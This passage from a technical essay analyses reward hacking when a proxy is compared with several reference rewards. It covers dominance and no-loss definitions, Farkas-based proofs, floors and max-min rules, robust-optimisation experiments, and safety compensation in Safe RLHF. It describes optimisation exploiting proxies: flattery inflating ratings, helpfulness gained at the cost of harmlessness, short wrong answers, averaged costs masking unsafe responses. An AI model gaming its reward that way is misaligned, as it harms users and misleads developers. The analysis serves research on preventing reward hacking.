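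A less strict version applies only to the end point of training. Hacking then occurs when a policy that scores strictly lower on the proxy dominates the policy that maximises it. Li and colleagues also test for hacking at the optimum, but against one true reward. The proxy [1, 3, 1] passes this version's test when the robot has enough battery for the whole house, because the best plan under that proxy is to clean everything and no plan dominates that. The same proxy fails if the battery lasts only long enough to clean either the bedroom or the other two rooms.

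*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) helps to explain how weak the test is. It shows that every Pareto-optimal policy for two groups maximises some weighted sum of their welfare, with non-negative weights. A proxy passes the test if its best policy maximises any such sum, however it ranks the other policies. This is a problem if training stops early.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead use the reference policy, the one training starts from, and ask whether optimising the proxy has left the true return below that policy's. With several reference rewards, hacking would mean that the optimised policy does worse than the reference policy on at least one of them and better on none. Suppose training on [1, 3, 1] makes the robot with the weak battery clean the bedroom. If it used to clean the attic and kitchen, that is hacking. If it used to do nothing, it isn't hacking, even though a much better plan was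 available, because Ann and Bob are both better off than before.

Their requirement that the proxy correlate with the true reward also needs restating, because there are now several references it might correlate with. Correlation with one is enough for their lower bound to rule out this kind of hacking when the proxy's gain exceeds the penalty term. The return on that reference has then risen, so the reference policy can't dominate the new one. The bound doesn't guarantee a gain on the other references.

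Two measures for text-to-image models come close to this definition. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each generated image with several reward models and compares it with an image from a baseline. The Joint Collapse Rate is the share of generated images that the baseline dominates, and the Joint Domination Rate is the share that dominate the baseline. These measures are meant to detect hacking that averages can hide, since a hacked reward may keep rising while the scores from other reward models fall.

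But an image with one inflated score has gained on that reward, so the baseline doesn't dominate it and the image doesn't count as collapsed. It is only left out of the Joint Domination Rate, as is any image that makes a reasonable trade-off. Dominance also gets harder with each additional reward. Ba and colleagues report a domination rate of 47.98% for two rewards and 17.10% for four.

### The proxies that pass

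The equation for the bedroom is an instance of a general result. Consider all stochastic policies, and suppose that at least one of them dominates another. Then a proxy is unhackable under the dominance definition exactly when there are weights w₁ to wₘ, none of them negative, and a constant c such that

J̃(π) = w₁J₁(π) + … + wₘJₘ(π) + c for every policy π.

One direction has a short proof. If π dominates π′, each difference Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π′) is zero or positive, so any sum of them with non-negative weights is too. The proxy therefore never ranks π′ above π.

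The other direction uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. If we treat each reference reward as an arrow, the non-negative weighted sums of these arrows fill a cone. If the proxy's arrow lies outside the cone, a flat sheet through the cone's tip separates the two. Moving at right angles to the sheet, toward the cone's side, then lowers the proxy without lowering any reference. The lemma states that either the proxy is in the cone or such a direction exists. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) gives the algebraic version as a rule of thumb. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them yields a single inequality that has no solution either.

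The proof that a proxy outside the cone is hackable has four steps.

1. Start from a policy that gives every action nonzero probability. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) pictures the occupancy measures of all policies as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, on which every return is linear. The starting policy lies inside this solid. By the lemma of Skalse and colleagues on visit counts, a real policy corresponds to every sufficiently nearby point, so small steps are possible in every direction within the solid.
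2. If the proxy is not a non-negative weighted sum plus a constant, Farkas' lemma supplies a direction z, among those that policies can take, along which the proxy falls and no reference does. (The constant appears because only differences between policies matter here.)
3. A step along z might leave every reference exactly level, which wouldn't be dominance. But some policy dominates another, so there is also a direction d, from the worse of these two policies to the better, along which no reference falls and at least one rises. Add a small multiple of d to z, small enough that the proxy still falls.
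4. Take a short step in the combined direction. The policy at the end dominates the one at the start but has a lower proxy return, so the proxy is hackable.

*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses nearly the same argument for two groups that merge their preferences. It also starts at an interior point and moves in a direction given by Farkas' lemma. The result also resembles Harsanyi's theorem, with the proxy in place of society's utility. Skalse and Abate allow weights of either sign in their version, because their theorem isn't about whether the combined ranking respects dominance. Here, a negative weight could make the proxy rank a dominated policy above the one that dominates it.

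The condition that some policy dominates another matters because without it every proxy would count as unhackable. The condition would fail if Bob wanted exactly the opposite of whatever Ann wanted. It also fails whenever a weighted sum of the references, with all weights positive, is constant, as when three people divide a fixed amount of money.

With one reference, the theorem reduces to the impossibility result of Skalse and colleagues. An unhackable proxy must be w₁J₁ + c, which orders policies exactly as the reference does if w₁ is positive and is trivial if w₁ is zero. With two references, each ratio of the weights gives an unhackable proxy that orders policies differently. The owner who trained the robot at three to one when the true weighting was equal had a hackable proxy under the combined-reference definition, but under the dominance definition both the three-to-one proxy [9, 4,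 3] and the equally weighted [3, 2, 3] are unhackable.

This is still a narrow range, because the dominance definition allows any disagreement about the weights on the references but no reward for anything else. Suppose user ratings reflect helpfulness and harmlessness, plus a small bonus for flattery that no combination of the two references can reproduce. However small the bonus is, the ratings are hackable, because some change of policy raises them by giving up a little helpfulness and harmlessness for more flattery. Considering only competent policies doesn't help, since the proof works on any set of policies that contains an open set.

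### Goals and lava

Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, study tasks in which an agent should reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. In their example, the agent moves around a grid with a goal square and a lava square, and reaching either ends the episode. One policy dominates another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit the lava, and it is strictly better on at least one of these counts at some time step. There are thus two references for each time step. A reward passes their test if no policy dominates the one it induces, which is the dominance definition applied only to the optimal policy.

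Most sensible-looking rewards fail this test. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 rewards that ranked lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies. For example, one failing reward gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary square and 0 for the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, wandering forever gives a total reward of −9 while entering lava gives −1, so an agent far from the goal gets more reward by entering the lava.

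Their remedy is to require

r_lava < r_ordinary/(1 − γ) < r_goal,

where γ is the discount factor and the middle term is the total reward for wandering forever. The theorem about weighted sums explains why this works. Let Gₜ and Oₜ be the probabilities that the agent has reached the goal and the lava by time t. If the agent collects the reward for either square once, on arrival, regrouping its expected return gives

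constant + Σ γᵗ · [((1 − γ)r_goal − r_ordinary) · Gₜ − (r_ordinary − (1 − γ)r_lava) · Oₜ].

The two inequalities hold exactly when both inner brackets are positive, which makes the reward a weighted sum of the references with positive weights. Such a reward never ranks a dominated policy above one that dominates it, even among policies far from optimal. For the failing reward, the bracket in front of Oₜ is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. Avoiding lava therefore has a negative weight, and the agent gets more reward for reaching the lava sooner.

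### A proxy that ignores Bob

The theorem allows weights of zero, so a proxy equal to Ann's reward alone, [3, 1, 0], is unhackable under the dominance definition. It would stay unhackable if a clean kitchen were worth 3,000 to Bob instead of 3. Suppose the robot has only enough battery to clean either the attic or the other two rooms. If it is trained on this proxy, it cleans the attic. Ann gets 3 and Bob gets nothing, although the other plan would have given Ann 1 and Bob 4.

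A supporter might call this a bad trade and leave it to whoever sets the exchange rates. But suppose the battery lasts for the whole house. Ann's reward gives 4 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and also 4 for cleaning all three rooms, so the robot may well leave the kitchen dirty. Bob then gets 1 instead of 4 and Ann gains nothing, so cleaning all three rooms dominates the robot's plan. The definition still doesn't count this as hacking, because it requires the proxy to rank the worse plan strictly higher, and here the proxy ties the two.

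One reply is to adopt a stricter definition that counts ties, so that a proxy is hackable if it ranks a dominated policy at least as high as one that dominates it. The unhackable proxies are then the weighted sums of the references in which every weight is positive. If a proxy is on the edge of the cone, a short step in some direction raises at least one reference, lowers none and leaves the proxy unchanged, and the new definition counts that tie as hacking. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) similarly pairs a weaker Pareto condition with non-negative weights and a stronger one with positive weights. Zhou and colleagues need strict inequalities for the same reason.

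Counting ties also makes the relationship to the combined-reference definition exact. By the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable against a weighted sum of the references only if it orders policies identically to that sum. So a non-trivial proxy is hackable under the tie-counting definition exactly when it is hackable against the weighted sum for all positive weights. One can therefore read the dominance definition as the combined-reference definition without a commitment to particular weights.

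Positive weights fix the case where Bob loses and nobody gains, but they do little about the trade. Giving Bob a thousandth of Ann's weight produces the proxy [3, 1.001, 0.003]. With a full battery, the robot now cleans the kitchen. With the weak battery, it still cleans the attic, which scores 3 while the other two rooms together score 1.004, so Bob still gets nothing.

To limit Bob's loss, the owner could require his expected return to be at least some floor, such as 1. That floor would rule out always cleaning the attic with the weak battery, whatever the weights are. But the owner would have to choose the number. Skalse and Abate also prove that a scalar Markovian reward can't generally express the goal of maximising one return subject to a floor on another, so the owner would usually have to enforce the floor separately from the proxy.

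Neither repair helps if the list of references is too inclusive. Ba and colleagues trained an image generator on the score of CLIP, a model that judges how well an image matches its text. After 400 steps, CLIP's average score was up 7.27% and that of ICT, another alignment-related reward model, was up 6.16%. The scores of two models of human preference, HPS and HP, were down 2.78% and 4.38%. The original generator dominates the trained one if only the two preference models are references, which makes this a clear case of hacking, but not if all four are. There is some reason to prefer the shorter list, since CLIP's score predicted people's choices between images only 60.30% of the time, compared with 88.47% for HP.

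The short wrong guesses that Li and colleagues describe raise the same difficulty. If brevity is a reference alongside correctness, a correct solution that is too long to earn the brevity reward doesn't dominate the guess, although a short correct answer does. In both cases, the sum of the two rewards passes even the tie-counting test, because both weights are positive. A defender can reply that brevity was only a convenience, never a reference, and that seems right. But someone has to decide that before training, and if a developer lists every channel as a reference, no positive weighted sum of them can ever be hacked under this definition.

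## The case for protecting each reference separately

When training on user ratings moves the chatbot from B (7 for helpfulness, 7 for harmlessness) to A (9 and 2), the dominance definition doesn't count this as hacking, because helpfulness went up. The people the chatbot now harms may find that hard to accept. Similarly, extra electricity doesn't make up for a flooded town. On this view, no gain elsewhere, however large, should offset certain losses, such as those to safety or to one person's basic interests.

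The *no-loss definition* therefore checks each reference on its own. A proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that, for at least one reference i,

J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and Jᵢ(π) > Jᵢ(π′).

In other words, the proxy forms a hackable pair with at least one reference. This is the strictest of the three definitions, because any change of policy that counts as hacking under the dominance definition, or against a weighted sum with non-negative weights, must lower at least one reference reward and so counts here as well.

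### Why no useful proxy passes

A proxy that ranks A above B is hackable because moving from B to A lowers harmlessness. A proxy that ranks B above A is also hackable, because moving from A to B lowers helpfulness from 9 to 7. An unhackable proxy therefore has to give the same score to any two policies that the references rank in opposite orders, including A and B.

Once policies can randomise, this leaves only proxies that score every policy the same. Suppose a non-trivial proxy is unhackable against two non-trivial references, R₁ and R₂, on a set of policies that contains an open set. By the theorem that Skalse and colleagues proved for a single reference, the proxy orders the policies exactly as R₁ does. By the same theorem, it orders them exactly as R₂ does. R₁ and R₂ must then order the policies identically, and if they don't, no such proxy exists. (A trivial reference can never fall,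 so it adds no condition, however much people care about it.)

With one reference, a robot that never randomises still has useful safe proxies. Ann's rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [3, 1, 0], and Bob's are [0, 1, 3]. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is safe for Ann, and [0, 0, 1] is safe for Bob. To look for a proxy that is safe for both, we can write it as [x, y, z] and make three comparisons, scoring each plan by adding the proxy's values for the rooms it cleans.

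1. Ann prefers the attic to the kitchen (3 against 0) and Bob prefers the kitchen (3 against 0). The proxy must tie them, so x = z.
2. Ann prefers the attic to the bedroom (3 against 1) and Bob prefers the bedroom (1 against 0), so x = y.
3. Ann prefers the attic to the bedroom and kitchen together (3 against 1) and Bob prefers the other two rooms (4 against 0), so x = y + z.

Together these give x = 2x, so the proxy is zero for every room.

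A tolerance for small losses helped both of the other definitions, but it does not help here. In each comparison, whichever option the proxy ranks higher, somebody loses at least one point out of a possible four. All three equations therefore still hold under any tolerance below one point.

The result for deterministic plans does depend on how much the two people disagree. If Carol, with rewards [3, 0, 1], replaced Bob, the proxy [1, 0, 0] would be safe for both her and Ann, because each cares more about the attic than about everything else combined. This proxy would also become unsafe if randomized plans were allowed. It gives 0.3 for cleaning the attic with probability 0.3 and 0 for cleaning the bedroom, but Ann gets 0.9 from the first and 1 from the second.

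### Weaker protections

The definition fails because it compares every policy with every other. A more modest version compares the trained policy only with the reference policy, the one that training started from, and requires

Jᵢ(π) ≥ Jᵢ(π_ref) for every i.

The reference policy always meets this requirement, so at least one policy does. If the chatbot starts at D (6 and 6), training may move it to B but not to A or C (2 and 9). But the rule protects a bad starting point as firmly as a good one. If the chatbot starts at A, every more harmless version is less helpful, so the rule forbids making it more harmless.

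The lower bound that Laidlaw and colleagues proved for a single true reward also holds for this version if the proxy correlates with every reference. If the gain in the proxy exceeds the penalty term calculated with the weakest correlation, no reference falls below its starting level. Such a proxy can exist even when people disagree. For example, if the reference policy cleans each room with probability 0.5, the equal-weight sum [3, 2, 3] correlates positively with both Ann's reward and Bob's.

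Three other rules don't need a starting policy. Fixed floors require Jᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for chosen numbers cᵢ. Developers who train assistants under constraints use rules of this kind. Strict priority, or lexicographic order, compares policies on the most important reference and uses the next one only to break a tie. The worst-off rule, or max-min, chooses the policy with the highest minᵢ Jᵢ(π).

The robot with the weak battery can clean either the attic or the other two rooms. If it cleans the attic with probability p and otherwise cleans the other two, then on average Ann gets 1 + 2p and Bob gets 4 − 4p. The rules choose quite different policies in this case.

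| Rule | Probability of cleaning the attic | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strict priority for Ann | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Strict priority for Bob | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Best for Ann with a floor of 1 for Bob | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Worst-off rule | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Strict priority doesn't depend on anyone's rating scale, because it never compares Ann's numbers with Bob's. A floor doesn't depend on the scale either, if it moves with the scale. The worst-off rule does compare Ann's numbers with Bob's. If Ann rates the rooms out of nine, as [9, 3, 0], she looks better off than she is, and the rule lowers the probability of cleaning the attic to 0.1. On her old scale she then gets 1.2 instead of 2. Exaggerating therefore reduces her influence under this rule, although it increased her influence over a sum of rewards.

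### Rankings that no scalar reward expresses

Skalse and Abate show that an engineer can almost never write one of these rules into the reward and train as usual. Their Corollaries 2 to 5 state, in order, when a scalar Markovian reward can produce each of the four rankings below.

| Ranking | π′ ranks above π when | A scalar reward can express it only if |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Jᵢ(π) < Jᵢ(π′) for the first i on which they differ | all the non-trivial references are equivalent or opposite to one another |
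| Worst-off rule | minᵢ Jᵢ(π) < minᵢ Jᵢ(π′) | one reference has the lowest return under every policy |
| Number of floors met | Jᵢ ≥ cᵢ holds for more references under π′ | no reference is above its floor under some policies and below it under others |
| Floor on J₁, then J₂ | J₁(π) < c and J₁(π) < J₁(π′), or both policies have J₁ ≥ c and J₂(π) < J₂(π′) | the two references are equivalent, or J₁ never crosses c |

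The printed definition of the third ranking mistakenly places the policy that meets fewer floors higher, although the proof uses the intended direction. The condition for the worst-off rule also needs another exception, for references that rank all policies in the same order. For example, if J₂ is always twice J₁ and J₁ can be positive or negative, neither reference is always the lowest, but R₁ alone expresses the ranking. Neither error affects cases where the references conflict.

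The proof for strict priority uses the theorem about hackable pairs. A scalar reward that expressed the ranking could never strictly reverse the first reference, so by the theorem the two would have to be equivalent. The scalar reward would then tie every pair of policies that the first reference ties, but strict priority uses the second reference to separate some of those pairs.

This argument also shows that a ranking can have a safe proxy even if no scalar reward expresses it. If a ranking puts Ann first and uses Bob's reward only to break ties, Ann's reward alone is a safe proxy, because it ignores the tie-breaks but never strictly reverses the ranking. The worst-off rule has no non-trivial safe proxy when the references conflict and each is sometimes the lowest. Such a proxy would have to order policies as Ann does among those that leave her worse off than Bob, and as Bob does among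 those that leave him worse off than Ann.

How much this matters in practice depends on how well a scalar reward can approximate the ranking. Skalse and Abate leave that question open, but the robot example gives some idea of the range. A scalar reward can approximate strict priority very closely. The proxy [3, 1.001, 0.003], which gives Bob a thousandth of Ann's weight, ranks the eight deterministic plans exactly as strict priority for Ann does. It sometimes misranks random plans, but a change that raises the proxy can never lower Ann's reward by more than 0.004.

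The approximation is poor for the worst-off rule. With the weak battery, if a weighted sum of the two references scores one option higher than the other, its optimum is either always to clean the attic or never to clean it, which leaves the worse-off person with 0 or 1 instead of 2. If the sum scores both options equally, the even split is optimal, but so is every other value of p. A floor for Bob has the same problem, since no weighted sum makes p = 0.75 the only optimum.

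Engineers can still train a policy to follow these rules. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priority and for floors, and they suggest that training could directly follow the gradient of any smooth function of the returns, including a softened version of the worst-off rule. Other designs make one reward channel depend on another, for example by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct. But the engineer has to change the training method or how the channels combine, because adjusting their weights isn't enough.

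### What the protections let through

Once a person's floor is met, it gives the robot no reason to raise that person's return further. Suppose the battery lasts for the whole house, Bob's floor is 1, and the robot otherwise does what is best for Ann. The robot may still leave the kitchen dirty, as it could when the proxy ignored Bob, because cleaning it adds nothing for Ann and Bob already gets 1 from the bedroom. The worst-off rule can also overlook this improvement. It ranks cleaning only the bedroom (1 for Ann and 1 for Bob) equally with cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 and 4), because the lowest return is 1 in both cases. The usual fix is a tie-break, such as comparing the next-worst-off person's returns or adding up the returns of each remaining policy.

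A more awkward problem is that optimisation tends to push a protected return down to the floor. With the weak battery, every increase in Ann's return comes out of Bob's, so the best permitted policy leaves Bob with exactly 1. If the owner has overestimated Bob's return by a tenth, Bob gets about 0.9. A safety margin helps, and here raising the floor to 1.2 lowers Ann's return by only 0.1. But the floor applies to Bob's average return, and here an average of 1 means he gets nothing on three days out of four and 4 on the remaining day. If Bob needs something every day, the reference has to measure that, because no floor on his expected return will guarantee it.

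The choice of floor can also look like guesswork. Among the useful policies, Ann's return is 3 minus half of Bob's, so each point added to Bob's floor lowers the most she can get by half a point. An owner who picks a floor therefore chooses a trade-off without stating an exchange rate. That isn't necessarily a fault, since "Bob gets at least 1" is probably easier to defend to Bob than a weight of 0.37, and it keeps its meaning when the robot gets a better battery. However, some floors can't be met together. If Bob must get at least 3, Ann can get at most 1.5, so a floor of 2 for her leaves no permitted policy.

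The verdict also depends on which references the developer chooses to protect. A longer list makes the dominance definition more lenient, because a small gain on any reference can rule out hacking, but it makes the no-loss definition stricter, because a small loss on any reference can establish it. If a developer lists brevity alongside correctness, the no-loss definition counts replacing a short wrong answer with a longer correct one as hacking whenever the proxy rewards the change. Strict priority has the same difficulty with the reference ranked first. With harmlessness first, C beats B, and a chatbot that refuses every request would beat both if it scored even slightly higher on harmlessness. Under the worst-off rule, adding a third resident who gets 0 from every plan makes all the plans tie.

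A defender can answer that only a few basic interests should get this protection and that the rest can be traded off. This seems right, and it fits the original motive better than protecting every reference would. But someone then has to decide in advance which interests are basic, and the developer still needs another standard for everything else.

Floors limit the damage but don't make the proxy safe. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking in practice means restricting the available policies or controlling the optimisation. A floor restricts the policies, but the set of policies well above it usually contains an open set, so their theorem still applies within the permitted region. Training can therefore still raise the proxy while lowering a protected reference down to its floor.

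### Guarding against every plausible true reward

The worst-off rule is also useful when there is only one true reward but nobody knows what it is. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* treats every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy, measured under the reference policy, as a candidate for the true reward. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return across these candidates. The candidates are the references here, and there are infinitely many of them.

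To find the worst candidate for a given policy, imagine an adversary who picks the true reward after seeing the policy. First rescale the proxy R̃ and all the candidates so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Every candidate then has the form

R = r · R̃ + √(1 − r²) · N,

where N has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy. The adversary controls only N, and does the most harm by making it low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy did. The resulting worst-case return is

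r · J̃(π) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − J̃(π)²),

where J̃(π) is the rescaled proxy return and χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Subtracting J̃(π)² removes the part of the move that lies along the proxy itself, which the adversary can't exploit. If the policy visits anything that the reference policy never visits, the correlation puts no limit on the reward there and the worst case has no lower bound.

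The reference policy scores exactly 0 on this measure, so a positive score guarantees an improvement under every candidate. If a policy's proxy return has risen, its score is positive exactly when J̃(π) > √((1 − r²) · χ²). Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives the same condition, so the new formula certifies the same policies as safe. It also gives the exact size of the worst case, which changes what training optimizes when no certificate is attainable.

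The experiments compare this method, called Max-Min, with Laidlaw and colleagues' training method, ORPO, which maximises the proxy return minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In all five environments the agent trains only on the proxy. The table gives returns relative to the reference policy, which scores 0.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min | True return, ORPO | True return, Max-Min |
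|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | speed replaces commuting time | −19,600 | −268 | 16.91 | 12.70 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | omits political cost | −5,310,000 | −63 | −1.04 | 1.25 |
| Insulin dosing | patient's costs replace health risk | −27.54 | −1.71 | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| Watering tomatoes | bonus for standing at a sprinkler | −1.51 | −1.37 | 6.28 | 4.56 |
| Language model | small reward model replaces a large one | −1.84 | −0.10 | 8.30 | 5.38 |

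Max-Min has a better worst-case return than ORPO in all five environments but a lower true return in three. In the pandemic simulator, ORPO's true return fell below the reference policy's, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, while Max-Min's did not. The tuning probably explains some of the pattern, because the experimenters chose r for Max-Min by its worst-case return and ORPO's setting by its true return, which a real designer couldn't see.

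Part of Max-Min's advantage also comes from better estimates of where the policy goes. Both methods generally rely on an auxiliary network for this, and the ORPO runs trained it only lightly. With fuller training of that network, ORPO's worst case improved to −8.79 for insulin dosing and to −1.09 for the tomatoes, which is better than Max-Min's. (The tomato figures leave out places that the reference policy never visited, and Max-Min went there less often.)

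All five worst-case scores for Max-Min are negative. The reference policy itself would score 0, so the trained policies are worse than the reference policy by Max-Min's own objective. The true return rose in every environment, although nothing guaranteed that it would.

The results also depend heavily on r. In the traffic simulator, the experimenters tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. The unscaled true return was about −750 at 0.3 and −733 at 0.4, compared with −1,004 for the reference policy. At the other seven values, it was lower than the reference policy's. The worst result, −1,428, came at 0.1, even though a low r should be more cautious because it gives the adversary more room. The designer therefore has to guess r instead of a floor. The paper suggests estimating r from a sample of situations where the true reward is known, or choosing a policy that would cause little regret whatever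 r turned out to be.

A narrower version, Linear Max-Min, considers only weighted sums of known features with non-negative weights. This is close to the problem of an owner who knows the references but not their weights, and here the guarantee does hold. In the traffic simulator, Linear Max-Min's return under the worst weighting was 0.20, compared with −0.69 for ORPO. In the pandemic simulator, the figures were 0.65 and −2.41. These tests used only the features in the proxy. When the experimenters instead used the features of the true reward, which brought in commuting time in the traffic simulator and political cost in the pandemic simulator, Linear Max-Min's worst-case return fell to −0.12 and −0.17 respectively.

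## What a weighted sum conceals from training, and what it does not

A developer who trains the chatbot on a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness gives the learning algorithm one number per response. Critics' complaint that this number hides trade-offs covers several problems. Better weights would solve some of them and make no difference to others.

### Different responses with the same score

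*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* gives the simplest example. A response to one of its mathematics problems can earn one point each for correctness, format and length. With equal weights, a correct answer that meets neither of the other requirements, [1, 0, 0], scores the same as a wrong answer that only has the right format, [0, 1, 0]. The paper calls this *profile aliasing*. Its main training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those whose total is above the group's average. Two responses in a group with the same total therefore get the same reinforcement, even if they earned their points for different things.

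If the weights are the true exchange rates, the tie is correct, because somebody who values format exactly as much as correctness has no reason to prefer either response. If the weights are wrong, the tie is a problem, but wrong weights also cause worse ones. For example, equal weights score a short, well-formatted wrong answer, [0, 1, 1], above the correct answer, [1, 0, 0], by 2 to 1.

A weighted sum ranks every correct answer above every wrong one only if the weight on correctness exceeds the other two weights combined. The paper also tries fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which just miss this condition because [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 1] both score 1.5. This tie may be one reason these weights helped only partly. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 would give all eight possible profiles different scores and rank every correct answer above every wrong one.

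Handling the rewards separately doesn't necessarily break a tie either. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, rescales each reward within the group before adding them. If every response earns the correctness point or the format point but not both, each response's two rescaled rewards are equal and opposite, so with equal weights they sum to zero.

### Small changes in the weights, large changes in behaviour

Suppose a developer can choose among three chatbot policies whose expected returns for helpfulness and harmlessness are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the policies score w, 1 − w and 0.6. The balanced policy is optimal for any w from 0.4 to 0.6. If w rises just above 0.6, the purely helpful policy becomes optimal, and the expected return for harmlessness falls from 0.6 to 0.

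*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains why the optimum moves in jumps. Once the weights are fixed, the sum is an ordinary scalar reward, and for any such reward some deterministic policy is optimal. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so as w changes, one policy stays optimal over a range of weights until another replaces it. A weight of 0.7 on helpfulness therefore doesn't produce a chatbot that is 70% helpful and 30% harmless. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* likewise finds that the weights can give poor control over which policy training reaches.

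When w rises from 0.6 to 0.61, the best attainable combined score also rises from 0.6 to 0.61, so a developer who looks only at that score sees a gain of 0.01 while harmlessness disappears.

Someone who treats the weights as exchange rates can reply that the jump barely reduces the combined reward. If the true weight is 0.59 and the developer trains with 0.61, the resulting policy is worth 0.59 instead of 0.6. Under the combined-reference definition, that loss of 0.01 would fall within any reasonable tolerance. The jump matters to people who expect small changes in the weights to change the policy gradually, and to people who care about harmlessness in its own right.

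Language-model training usually softens the jump by penalizing movement away from the reference policy. With a penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the three return vectors belong to three kinds of response, and the reference policy gives each kind a third of the time. Raising w from 0.59 to 0.61 then lowers average harmlessness only from 0.36 to 0.32 when β = 0.1, but from 0.44 to 0.16 when β = 0.01.

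Another remedy is to change the scalarization. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends the Tchebycheff scalarization, which multiplies each return's shortfall from its best attainable value by a weight and minimises the largest result. If the chatbot may randomise between its three policies, equal weights give the balanced policy. Weights of 0.61 and 0.39 give about 0.67 for helpfulness and 0.49 for harmlessness, so harmlessness falls much less than under the weighted sum, where it went from 0.6 to 0.

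### Compromises that a sum cannot single out

If a worse policy, (0.4, 0.4), replaces the balanced one, its weighted sum is 0.4 whatever the weights are, while the better of the two extreme policies always scores at least 0.5. So no weights select the new policy, even though neither extreme dominates it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* gives another example in which weighted sums miss Pareto-optimal policies when only deterministic policies are allowed.

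This changes if policies can be random. A developer who tosses a fair coin to choose between the two extremes gets (0.5, 0.5) on average, which dominates (0.4, 0.4). Any mixture of two achievable return vectors is also achievable, so the set of achievable vectors is convex. Every Pareto-optimal vector therefore maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights.

To see why, take a Pareto-optimal vector v. The vectors that beat v on every reference form a convex region with its corner at v, and no achievable vector lies in that region. Since the set of achievable vectors is also convex, a hyperplane separates the two, and its normal vector gives the weights. None of the weights can be negative, because the region of better vectors extends upward without limit along every reference.

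So weighted sums don't hide any part of the Pareto front, provided that policies can randomise, but they can't always pick out a single point on it. For example, the robot's coin toss between the attic and the other two rooms is optimal only at equal weights, where every other mixture ties with it, so a training run could end at any of them. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves, under an assumption about the environment, that only a mixture of the two policies at the ends of an edge can reach the points along it.

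A curved function of the returns can be highest at a mixture. For example, the sum of the square roots of the two returns is highest only at the even mixture. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the best policy under any strictly increasing function is always Pareto optimal and needs to mix at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. But by Skalse and Abate's theorem, no scalar Markovian reward ranks all policies the way a curved function like the sum of square roots does.

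The coin toss may not really be a compromise. It achieves (0.5, 0.5) by giving half the users a helpful but harmful response and the other half a harmless but useless one. Expected returns don't distinguish this from a chatbot whose every response earns (0.5, 0.5). If value is linear in each response's rewards, the two are equally good. But if a response is worth its helpfulness multiplied by its harmlessness, every response from the coin toss is worth 0, while every response from the other chatbot is worth 0.25.

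| Policy | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every response earns (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

On this view, the policy that looked dominated is better, so the reply based on convexity works only for people who care about averages.

For a language model, this problem is easy to solve by using the product as the reward for each response. Skalse and Abate's result that designers usually can't adjust a reward to match someone's attitude to risk doesn't prevent this. A language model's state includes everything it has written so far, so a reward given at the end can be any function of the whole response. Training on a single number therefore still works if that number is the product instead of the weighted sum. A developer who wants to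 maximise the product of the averages can't use this solution, because that product depends on all the responses together.

### Averages over prompts

An expected return is also an average over prompts, which causes problems even when the rewards are kept separate. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm (the cost). It then maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average cost over prompts and responses below a limit.

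A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give unsafe responses, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose the limit is zero and the responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy passes, but the second response is unsafe.

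A fixed weighted sum would not link the two prompts in this way. If the policy can respond to each prompt independently, it maximises the average sum by maximising the sum on each prompt separately, so the −10 on one prompt does not affect the other. (It may still give a harmful response if the help outweighs the harm at the chosen weights.) Safe RLHF links the prompts through the shared limit on average cost, which it enforces by applying a penalty weight to cost and lowering that weight while the average is within the limit. An extremely safe response to one prompt therefore reduces the penalty for harm on all the others.

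Part of the problem is the unit in which cost is measured. Peng and colleagues describe a cost model fitted so that the cost is also the log-odds that a response is unsafe. A cost of 5 then means a 99.3% chance that the response is unsafe, and a cost of −10 means a chance of about 0.005%. When these costs are averaged, the extra certainty that one response is safe offsets the near certainty that the other is unsafe. Averaging the two probabilities instead would give about 50%, which hardly any developer would accept as a limit.

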